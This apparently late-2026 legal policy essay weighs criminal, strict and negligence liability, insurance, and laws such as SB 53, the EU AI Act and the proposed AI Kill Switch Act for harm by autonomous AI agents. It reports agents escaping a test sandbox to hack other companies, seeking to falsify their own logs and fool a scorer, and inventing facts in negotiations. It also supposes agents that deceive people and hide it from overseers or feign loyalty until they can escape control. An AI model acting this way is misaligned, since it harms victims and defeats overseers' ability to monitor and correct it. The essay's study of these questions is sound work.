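In a hacking case, persistence shows that an agent was pursuing a goal, but the CFAA also depends on whether the access was unauthorized, and an agent can be very persistent while believing it is allowed in. The July agent's description of its own attack as "arguably unauthorized" was much better evidence about authorization than any number of workarounds. In the UK test, the evidence about what the agent believed was mixed.

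In criminal law, Gervais and Nay would rely only on the humans' recklessness and would not use the factors to convict anyone through a machine's guilty mind. This also limits how far their proposal can help with civil claims under the CFAA, because the same words define the crime and the civil wrong. The Ninth Circuit applied the rule of lenity to Amazon's claim even though nobody was being prosecuted.

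### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would change the CFAA itself and impose criminal and civil liability on an agent's operator, roughly the deployer or user, and on its developer. Hawley announced the bill in a news release dated October 1, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, and Graham reported the same day that the two senators had introduced it.

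Published accounts of the bill differ about what each would have to know:

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| As 葉 describes the bill | Knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |
| As Roll Call describes Hawley's plan | Deployed the agent recklessly | Designed the agent recklessly |

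If the law requires knowledge, the marketing firm is not liable, because it had no idea the agent would break in anywhere. Such a rule would mostly cover operators who were already close to guilty. If recklessness is enough, the firm could be liable once someone there had seen a warning and ignored it. The first version is also oddly worded, since it seems to make liability depend on whether the agent was reckless, which would bring back the puzzle about a machine's state of mind.

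The developer's rule, in 葉's account, is much stricter. Any company that trains a strong coding agent should know by now that the agent can hack, so the rule's first half would almost always be satisfied. The case would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a negligence test with criminal penalties. This would probably be the most useful of the three repairs for the parts company, which could sue the developer under a law that covers financial losses without finding anyone who wanted the break-in. It would still lose if the safeguards were reasonable and the agent got around them.

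Congress could not use the bill to punish anyone for the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. According to Roll Call, Hawley wants the bill to make clear, among other things, that hacking penalties apply to people who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The penalties already apply to them, and Alston & Bird consider this the easy case because the agent is the user's instrument.

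### Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud

Prosecutors in the United Kingdom traditionally had to prove that one of a company's most senior people had a guilty mind, which made large companies hard to convict. Since September 2025, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization has been criminally liable if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients, even if no manager knew. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

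An "associated person" can be an employee, a subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for the organization. Suppose a large travel company's salesperson tells customers that a hotel has one room left when it has 40. If the lie was dishonest and meant to win the sale, the company could be guilty. Now suppose an AI agent that the company told to increase sales comes up with the same lie. This isn't far-fetched. When Gervais and Nay had pairs of agents negotiate 100 software deals, the agents made up budget limits that nobody had given them. But an AI agent is not a person in English law, so it can't be an associated person, and the company has not committed this offence. (A manager who discovered the lies and left the agent running might be committing fraud personally.)

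Parliament could change "associated person" to "associated person or AI system", but that would fix only part of the problem, because the offence would still require somebody to have committed fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty. A workable version would have to describe the forbidden act without any mental state. For example, Parliament could make it an offence to fail to prevent an AI agent from entering a computer without permission. That would extend the offence to hacking, which it doesn't currently cover even when humans do it. With a defence for reasonable precautions, this version would closely resemble the developer's rule in the Hawley and Murphy bill.

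### Punishment without a guilty mind

*Morissette v. United States* (1952) is the classic US authority against convicting someone of a crime that nobody meant to commit. Joseph Morissette took old bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap, believing that the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had to prove that he meant to steal. Most people would agree with that result, and imprisoning a software engineer because an AI agent unexpectedly broke into a system seems unfair for the same reason.

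Some offences do not require a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. The prosecution had to prove that he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to, but not that he meant any harm or even knew he was breaking the law. He was fined $250. Such offences are easier to accept when the penalty is small and the accused could have avoided the violation.

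The objection is therefore much stronger against prison than against fining a company. A fine takes no one's liberty, although shareholders and employees may bear some of its cost. A company that releases a capable agent without sensible safeguards also deserves some blame for that choice, even if the agent chose the target. The fairest charge would be unsafe deployment, since that is what the company's people did and a hacking conviction would imply an intention they never had.

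The Hawley and Murphy bill is hardest to defend on this point. 葉 reports that Murphy said executives could face prison when their companies' agents cause damage. Under a "should have known" standard, that could include an executive who honestly failed to see the risk. Requiring proof that the executive actually knew of the danger would answer most of the objection, and the "should have known" standard could still apply to civil claims. The proof requirement would also give some protection to security researchers, who have to run agents that can hack to find out what those agents do.

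## Liability without proof of fault

Fining a company for harm that none of its people meant to cause is controversial, but courts have ordered compensation for such harm for centuries. Under strict liability, a developer would owe compensation even if it had been careful, and the victim would not have to find out what the developer did wrong. Two long-established forms of strict liability cover harm from wild animals and from abnormally dangerous activities.

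### Tigers, elephants and straying cattle

An animal acts on its own, but it has no legal duties to breach and can't be sued. Someone injured by an animal therefore can't rely on vicarious liability, because the animal has committed no legal wrong for which its owner could be held responsible. Courts instead made whoever owns or keeps a wild animal directly liable for the physical harm it does. A man who keeps a tiger in a cage that passes every inspection must still pay if the lock fails and the tiger mauls a neighbor. The modern American summary of tort law classifies an animal as wild if its kind has not generally been domesticated and it is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

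An animal's tameness makes no difference to liability if its species counts as dangerous. In the English case *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a performer. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow but held the circus liable because elephants as a species count as dangerous.

Owners of domesticated animals usually face strict liability only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal was unusually dangerous for its kind, although many US states have stricter laws on dog bites. A separate rule makes livestock owners pay for physical harm their animals do when they stray onto someone else's land.

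An agent that enters a stranger's server by accident is somewhat like straying cattle, and a developer that has seen its model get around restrictions is a little like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. Courts do not seem to have applied any of these rules about animals to software. The rules mainly show that the law can make someone pay for harm caused by a thing that acts by itself, without first deciding whether the thing had duties or a guilty mind.

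The comparison with animals is less clear about who should pay. Liability for an animal falls on its owner or keeper, not its breeder. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers is fairly clearly the keeper. When the developer runs the model and rents out access, both the developer and the customer have some control over it, and a court would have to decide which of them is the keeper.

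### Is running an AI agent like blasting?

The rule on dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent engineers and knew nothing about the shafts, but he still had to pay for the damage. American courts apply a rule derived from this one to activities such as blasting and storing explosives.

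Under the most recent US test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Many courts still use an older test, in which they weigh six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether the location suits it, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

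Supporters of strict liability argue mostly that reasonable care cannot prevent all harm. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that the rule suits AI because its creators have acknowledged that even they do not know what good or harm the technology can do. No training method rules out harmful choices, which also supports the case for strict liability.

A developer could respond by citing *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a rail tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. The appeals court refused to apply strict liability because careful handling would have prevented the leak. OpenAI could similarly point out that better monitoring and isolation would very likely have stopped the July attack. Arguing this would come close to admitting negligence, but a court might accept the defense and might add that the agents copied data and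 physically hurt nobody.

Common usage is a further obstacle. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that common usage rules out strict liability altogether under the recent formulation, and expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers. Much would depend on how a judge described the activity. Using an agent to answer email is common, but only a few companies train models that can break out of a sandbox. A court may still treat that training as common, because the official commentary treats electricity lines as common when only a few companies run them but most people are connected to one.

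Courts have also generally refused to impose this kind of liability on sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users. A gun shop is not strictly liable for shootings. A developer that sells access to its model looks like a seller, so the parts company would have trouble using the rule against the developer of the marketing firm's agent. In July, however, OpenAI was running its own agents on its own computers, which is closer to setting off the dynamite than to selling it. The rule seems to fit internal testing better than commercial release, though a claimant would still struggle to meet both conditions.

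### An honest user, a careful developer and a stolen identity

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody may be liable for some harmful acts by agents, has made the most detailed case for strict liability. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), he imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that even a careful user would not notice or prevent it. The victims can't show that the user was careless. To win against the developer, they would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

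The liability gap exists only if the developer was also careful, or if the victims can't prove otherwise. It matters more now that the US government is relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, but those laws might impose no liability in Weil's identity thief example.

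Weil also thinks courts examine carelessness too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system. A developer that had to pay for every accident would have a reason to consider both, and to look for safety methods that are not yet standard.

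The argument is most persuasive when the victim is not a customer of the agent's provider. The owner of a server breached by an agent, for example, cannot respond by switching to a competitor, as a customer could.

Ramakrishnan would close much of the same gap while keeping negligence as the basis for liability. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, the court would let the victim's case go to the jury with no other evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan would also have courts extend the duty of care to some financial losses from such acts, which would help the parts company. The main difference from Weil's approach is that a developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

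### Three proposals compared

Weil helped design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which covers acts like the identity theft. The developer would have to pay if the victim proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that require a mental state, a court would presume that the agent had the mental state a jury would infer from similar behavior by a human, and the developer could try to rebut this.

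In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over what their agents do. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

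The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill declares the development, training and release of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous, which avoids the argument about dynamite.

| | Rhode Island SB 358 | CLAIM Act draft | Future of Life Institute model bill |
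|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, if the user and any firm that adapted the model are innocent | The developer | Every large developer that contributed to the model, each for the full amount |
| For what harm | Acts that would be torts if a human did them | Harm that the developer's agents cause | Catastrophic harm that the model causes |
| Threshold | None in Weil's description | None in Stanciuc's description | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
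| Is reasonable care a defense? | No | No | No |
| Other defenses | The user or another firm should have foreseen the act, or a human who behaved that way would not have had the required mental state | None in Stanciuc's description | The developer's contribution was too remote from the harm |

The model bill also bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously or unexpectedly. California's AB 316 already bars the autonomy defense. The model bill covers only companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, a threshold that legislatures could change.

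The bill's threshold would exclude every AI incident described so far, including the attack on Hugging Face. A developer whose models caused 99 deaths in a year would owe nothing under the bill, though the families could still bring ordinary claims. But the threshold may be easier to reach than it looks, because the bill counts deaths from all of a developer's models together over 12 months. If 500 million people a year asked those models about their health, 100 deaths from bad answers would be one for every five million users.

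The provision on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is also odd. It makes a developer that releases one strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm for five years. Developers that keep their models private have no such foreseeability or time limit on their liability. If a court read this provision as replacing the general rule, a company could reduce its liability by giving up control of its model.

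### What strict liability could cost

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer bear all the costs of a useful activity even though the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot earns its developer $50 million a year and gives patients another $200 million of benefit that the developer can't charge for. Even though the developer takes reasonable care, the chatbot occasionally suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and these errors cause $80 million of harm a year. Society is $170 million a year better off with the chatbot, but under strict liability the developer loses $30 million a year and withdraws it. Ramakrishnan thinks something like this has probably happened with vaccines.

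Weil responds that governments should subsidize the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. A $40 million grant would keep the chatbot in business, but it wouldn't necessarily change how the model behaves. If a user asks about safe doses of a common medicine and the developer must pay for any resulting overdose, the developer has a reason to make the model refuse, however large the grant. To fix that, a government would have to subsidize particular answers, which Ramakrishnan reasonably considers unlikely.

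Strict liability is also harsh on careful firms. A developer that took every worthwhile precaution owes as much for each accident as one that took none. Care still saves money by reducing accidents, and someone has to bear the loss when both the developer and the victim were careful. But a strict liability verdict, unlike a negligence verdict, doesn't show that a company behaved badly, so careful firms lose a way to show the public that they are better than their rivals. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Either kind of liability could have that effect, since the logs that explain an accident also help to prove who caused it.

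General-purpose models are harder to insure than narrow ones because neither the developer nor the insurer can list everything customers might do with them. Courts have used similar reasoning to protect companies from liability when their non-defective components are used in other firms' defective products.

The same variety makes it seem unfair to hold developers liable for choices made by deployers. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is then misdiagnosed. Few people would want the original developer to pay. Rhode Island's bill largely avoids this result, because the developer pays only when nobody in between could have foreseen the harm, but the model bill does not. If a power company ignored the developer's written warnings, gave an agent control of its network with no human approval, and blacked out a city, the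 developer would owe the full amount. It could claim a contribution under the bill only from other developers, and it could not enforce a contract that required the power company to cover the cost.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends this by arguing that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix a model. That is a good reason to protect a plumber who subscribes to a debt-collection agent, but a poor one to protect the power company from contributing. The bill still lets victims sue the power company under other laws.

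Many of Ramakrishnan's examples involve a person who misuses a model or retrains it badly. They are weak objections to a rule that covers only harm an AI system causes without a person directing it. Nobody in the identity theft example wanted stolen identities, and preventing the agent's phishing would sacrifice no benefits. Ramakrishnan also accepts that liability without proof of fault may be plausible when a chatbot clearly malfunctions. A rule like Rhode Island's is therefore easier to defend than general strict liability for AI. It would still make developers more cautious about building persistent agents, even though persistence is useful in most tasks and harmful in only a few.

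### A defendant who cannot pay

Strict liability gives a company the right incentives only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and its agents cause a $100 billion loss. A court could order the developer to pay all of it, but the developer would go bankrupt and the victims would collect at most $10 billion. The developer's shareholders would lose no more than their investment. The developer therefore faces only a tenth of the cost it might impose on others.

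Say the chance of the loss is 1 percent a year, and a precaution costing $80 million a year would halve it. The precaution saves $500 million in expected losses, so it is well worth having. The developer's own expected costs give a different answer:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Does it pay the developer to take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $100 million | $130 million | No |
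| Negligence, no insurance | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, fully insured at a price that reflects the risk | $1 billion | $580 million | Yes |

Under strict liability, the precaution only halves what the developer expects to pay, from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer would not spend $80 million on it. Under negligence, the precaution removes the liability altogether, so the developer would take it. When a company can't pay for the worst case, the stricter rule can therefore produce less care. This is a serious problem for strict liability, but the advantage of negligence is easily lost. If victims could prove carelessness only half the time, the developer would expect to pay $50 million without the precaution and would skip it. And if the precaution cost $300 million, which would still be worthwhile, neither rule would lead the developer to take it without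 insurance.

Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for the risk in advance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that legislatures require coverage that rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model if it could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself. The insurer would have good reason to check the developer's safety claims because its own money would be at stake.

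The arrangement works only if insurers can judge the risk. They have few past claims to learn from, and an insurer that could not tell careful developers from careless ones would charge both the same. Insurers might also refuse to sell $100 billion of coverage at any price, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil seems willing to accept that. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a compromise for the nuclear industry. It requires operators to buy insurance but caps their liability, leaving the public to bear losses above the cap. Weil opposes a cap for AI because developers would then have less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

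The Future of Life Institute's model bill does not require insurance, even though it covers only catastrophes. If the developer in the example were the only company responsible, its victims would be owed $100 billion but would collect $10 billion.

### Charging for the near miss

Some losses are too large even for insurers to cover. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an accident that kills a million people, which at $10 million per death would mean $10 trillion in damages. Lawsuits would be impossible after an accident that destroyed the courts or killed everyone.

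Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks through punitive damages in near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish malicious or reckless conduct.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of damage each. The jury finds that deploying the agent also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion). Split equally among the 100 participants, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

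That is a ratio of 200 to 1. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above a single-digit ratio will be constitutional. Weil acknowledges this problem and the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, but argues that some precedents allow high ratios and that courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement.

The jury's estimate of the risk is a bigger worry. If the jury put it at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and it is hard to see what evidence would show which figure was right. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk depends on such a guess, and that a jury makes its guess after seeing how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator who guesses wrong can revise the rule, while a company may not survive a mistaken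 $2 billion judgment.

The calculation also works only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the same agent had a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident first, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which is twice what the developer in the earlier example owns. Near-miss damages therefore don't remove the need for insurance. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends combining strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody can insure.

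The approach depends on small accidents revealing which systems are dangerous. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a more capable system that pretends to serve its users until it has a chance to escape human control. Weil accepts that developers may take too much risk if they expect few near misses, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer could train its agents to stop deceiving trial participants without making them any less likely to deceive their overseers when more is at stake.

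## Duties imposed before any harm occurs

A court usually can't act on an accident until people have been hurt, and it can't award damages for a near miss that nobody knows about. Some newer laws impose duties earlier, requiring developers to publish a safety plan, let a person keep control of the system, or tell the government when something goes wrong. Several of these laws expressly cover AI systems that act without a human wrongdoer, but most define that conduct so narrowly that they probably don't cover the incidents of 2026.

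### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The plan must address the risk that a model evades oversight.

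A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model. This includes giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is a form of misuse. It also includes carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and evading the control of the model's developer or user. Neither of these last two requires a human wrongdoer or proof of what the model intended.

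The duty to report is narrower than the duty to plan. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, that results in death or injury
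- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The July agents looked for ways to falsify their own logs and fool OpenAI's scorer during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that cheating on a test doesn't show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths.

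*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable loss of control, which requires that somebody be hurt. A California State Senate press release on the bill had listed "loss of model control" among the events companies would report, without mentioning that requirement.

The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. According to the same press release, SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. The published plan could still help a victim in a negligence case, because a developer that broke its own safety rules would have trouble arguing it had been careful. Incident reports are less useful to victims because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish only an anonymized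 annual summary of them.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these incidents and warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The authorities may learn more from these warnings than from the reporting duty, since staff can see a danger growing before any reportable incident occurs.

### New York and Illinois

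New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
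| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Can a victim sue under it? | The law creates no such claim | No | No |

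Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A short deadline therefore doesn't speed up detection. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit would have shortened only the time between noticing the false tip and telling the police.

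A reporting deadline would matter more when a company knows about an incident and delays disclosing it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. But the state deadlines may not have covered these breaches, because they apply only to critical safety incidents and there is no sign that anyone was killed or injured.

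Of the three states, only Illinois requires this kind of audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

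Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as a check on compliance with the law's requirements for the safety plan, so the audit's value depends heavily on the plan. A developer might promise to monitor every released model but make only vague promises about models in testing. If an unmonitored test agent then broke into another company, as happened in July, the auditor might find that the developer had complied with its plan. An auditor can object to a missing topic more easily than to a weak precaution.

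### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, grading exams and operating critical infrastructure. Article 14 of the act lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected behavior
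- stay aware of the human tendency to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The business using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement covers risks from ordinary use as well as from foreseeable misuse, so it applies just as well when the system itself chooses the harmful action. (Whether a person can keep up with a fast agent is another matter.)

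Its narrow scope is a bigger limitation. If a recruitment agency's AI agent starts rejecting applicants for reasons nobody gave it, the agency must have someone able to notice and reverse the decisions. But the marketing firm's price-collecting agent, which broke into the parts company's servers, would not usually count as high-risk.

These duties have also not started yet. An amendment this year moved their start date from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

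### Loss of control in the EU's code of practice

Separate EU duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. If developers of the most powerful models sign its safety chapter, they must assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

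The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. A developer must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and must not proceed if the model's risk exceeds that level. The code also tells developers to consider a model's abilities and its tendencies, such as "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. This fits the July agents much better than the California definition does, because it covers a model's tendencies before anyone gets hurt.

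The AI Act requires developers of these models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack, but Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. OpenAI might also argue that these duties apply only to models on the European market, whereas most of the agents ran on an unreleased one.

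### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the federal government order a company to stop its AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, though the bill's text is dated July 13.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of these had occurred:

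- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

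All of these describe the system's own conduct, so the bill is unusual in focusing mainly on harm that an AI system causes on its own. It is less clear whether the bill covers an agent that pursues its user's goal by harmful means, such as using a stolen password to fetch a sales file. However, the bill's examples of loss of control include changing safety restrictions without permission and disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, and a court could read those as covering harmful means.

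Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. The Secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. These measures would be important if, for example, a hospital or power company relied on the model.

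A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, far more than any penalty under the state laws. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

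The bill might not have covered the July attack that its sponsors cited. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. The bill also applies only to companies that make the technology available to others, which could exclude the unreleased model behind most of the attack. Both limits seem like mistakes, since several of the worst known incidents happened during testing.

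The bill also seems to exclude developers that only publish a model's weights for download. This is sensible in one respect, because such developers cannot switch off other people's copies. As of August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Who is responsible when a car drives itself?

A shutdown order stops a system but does not settle who was responsible for what it did. For cars, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from the person in the driver's seat to a company once the vehicle drives itself. The Act grew out of recommendations by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission.

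The government may authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or watching it. The safety standard must be at least that of "careful and competent human drivers". A company, such as the manufacturer or software developer, must accept responsibility for each authorized vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must be reputable and have enough money to meet its obligations.

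Suppose a commuter switches on an authorized car's self-driving feature, and the car goes too fast in a 30-mile-an-hour zone and hits a cyclist. The consequences would be divided like this:

| | What happens |
|---|---|
| The commuter | Cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drove, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance |
| The authorized company | Faces regulatory action, which can include a fine, an order to fix the problem, or loss of the car's authorization |
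| The cyclist | Claims from the car's insurer under a 2018 law without proving anyone careless; the insurer can then try to recover the money from the company |

The speeding is a "traffic infraction" under the act because it would have been an offence if a person had been in control of the car. The regulator can therefore identify wrongful driving without deciding what the car intended or treating it as if it had broken a duty of its own.

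The commuter loses the immunity if the car asks them to take over and they fail to respond in the time allowed. They must therefore stay fit to drive, and can't sleep through the journey. A licensed operator has its own duties for a vehicle with nobody on board who could take over. A company that hides or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and its senior managers may too. The government aims to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

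A similar law for AI agents would settle whether the plumber, the software company or the developer was in charge in the debt-collection example. If the law had required one of them to accept responsibility before the agent could contact anyone, the builder would have known whom to pursue.

But driving is much easier to regulate, because traffic law already describes good driving in detail and a regulator can compare a car with human drivers. Nobody has written an equivalent for an agent that can do anything a person can do on a computer. Regulators could more realistically begin with agents that have one narrow job, such as collecting debts. The handover to a human is also harder to copy, because a car can signal when a human needs to take over, while an agent that has gone beyond its task may give no signal.

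### Advance rules or lawsuits?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prefers lawsuits to new rules, told a House committee on September 15, 2026, that the government should not give AI developers "a blank check on liability", because being held responsible makes them careful (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, he blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management and said AI companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

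David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, likewise wants product liability instead of government approval of models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

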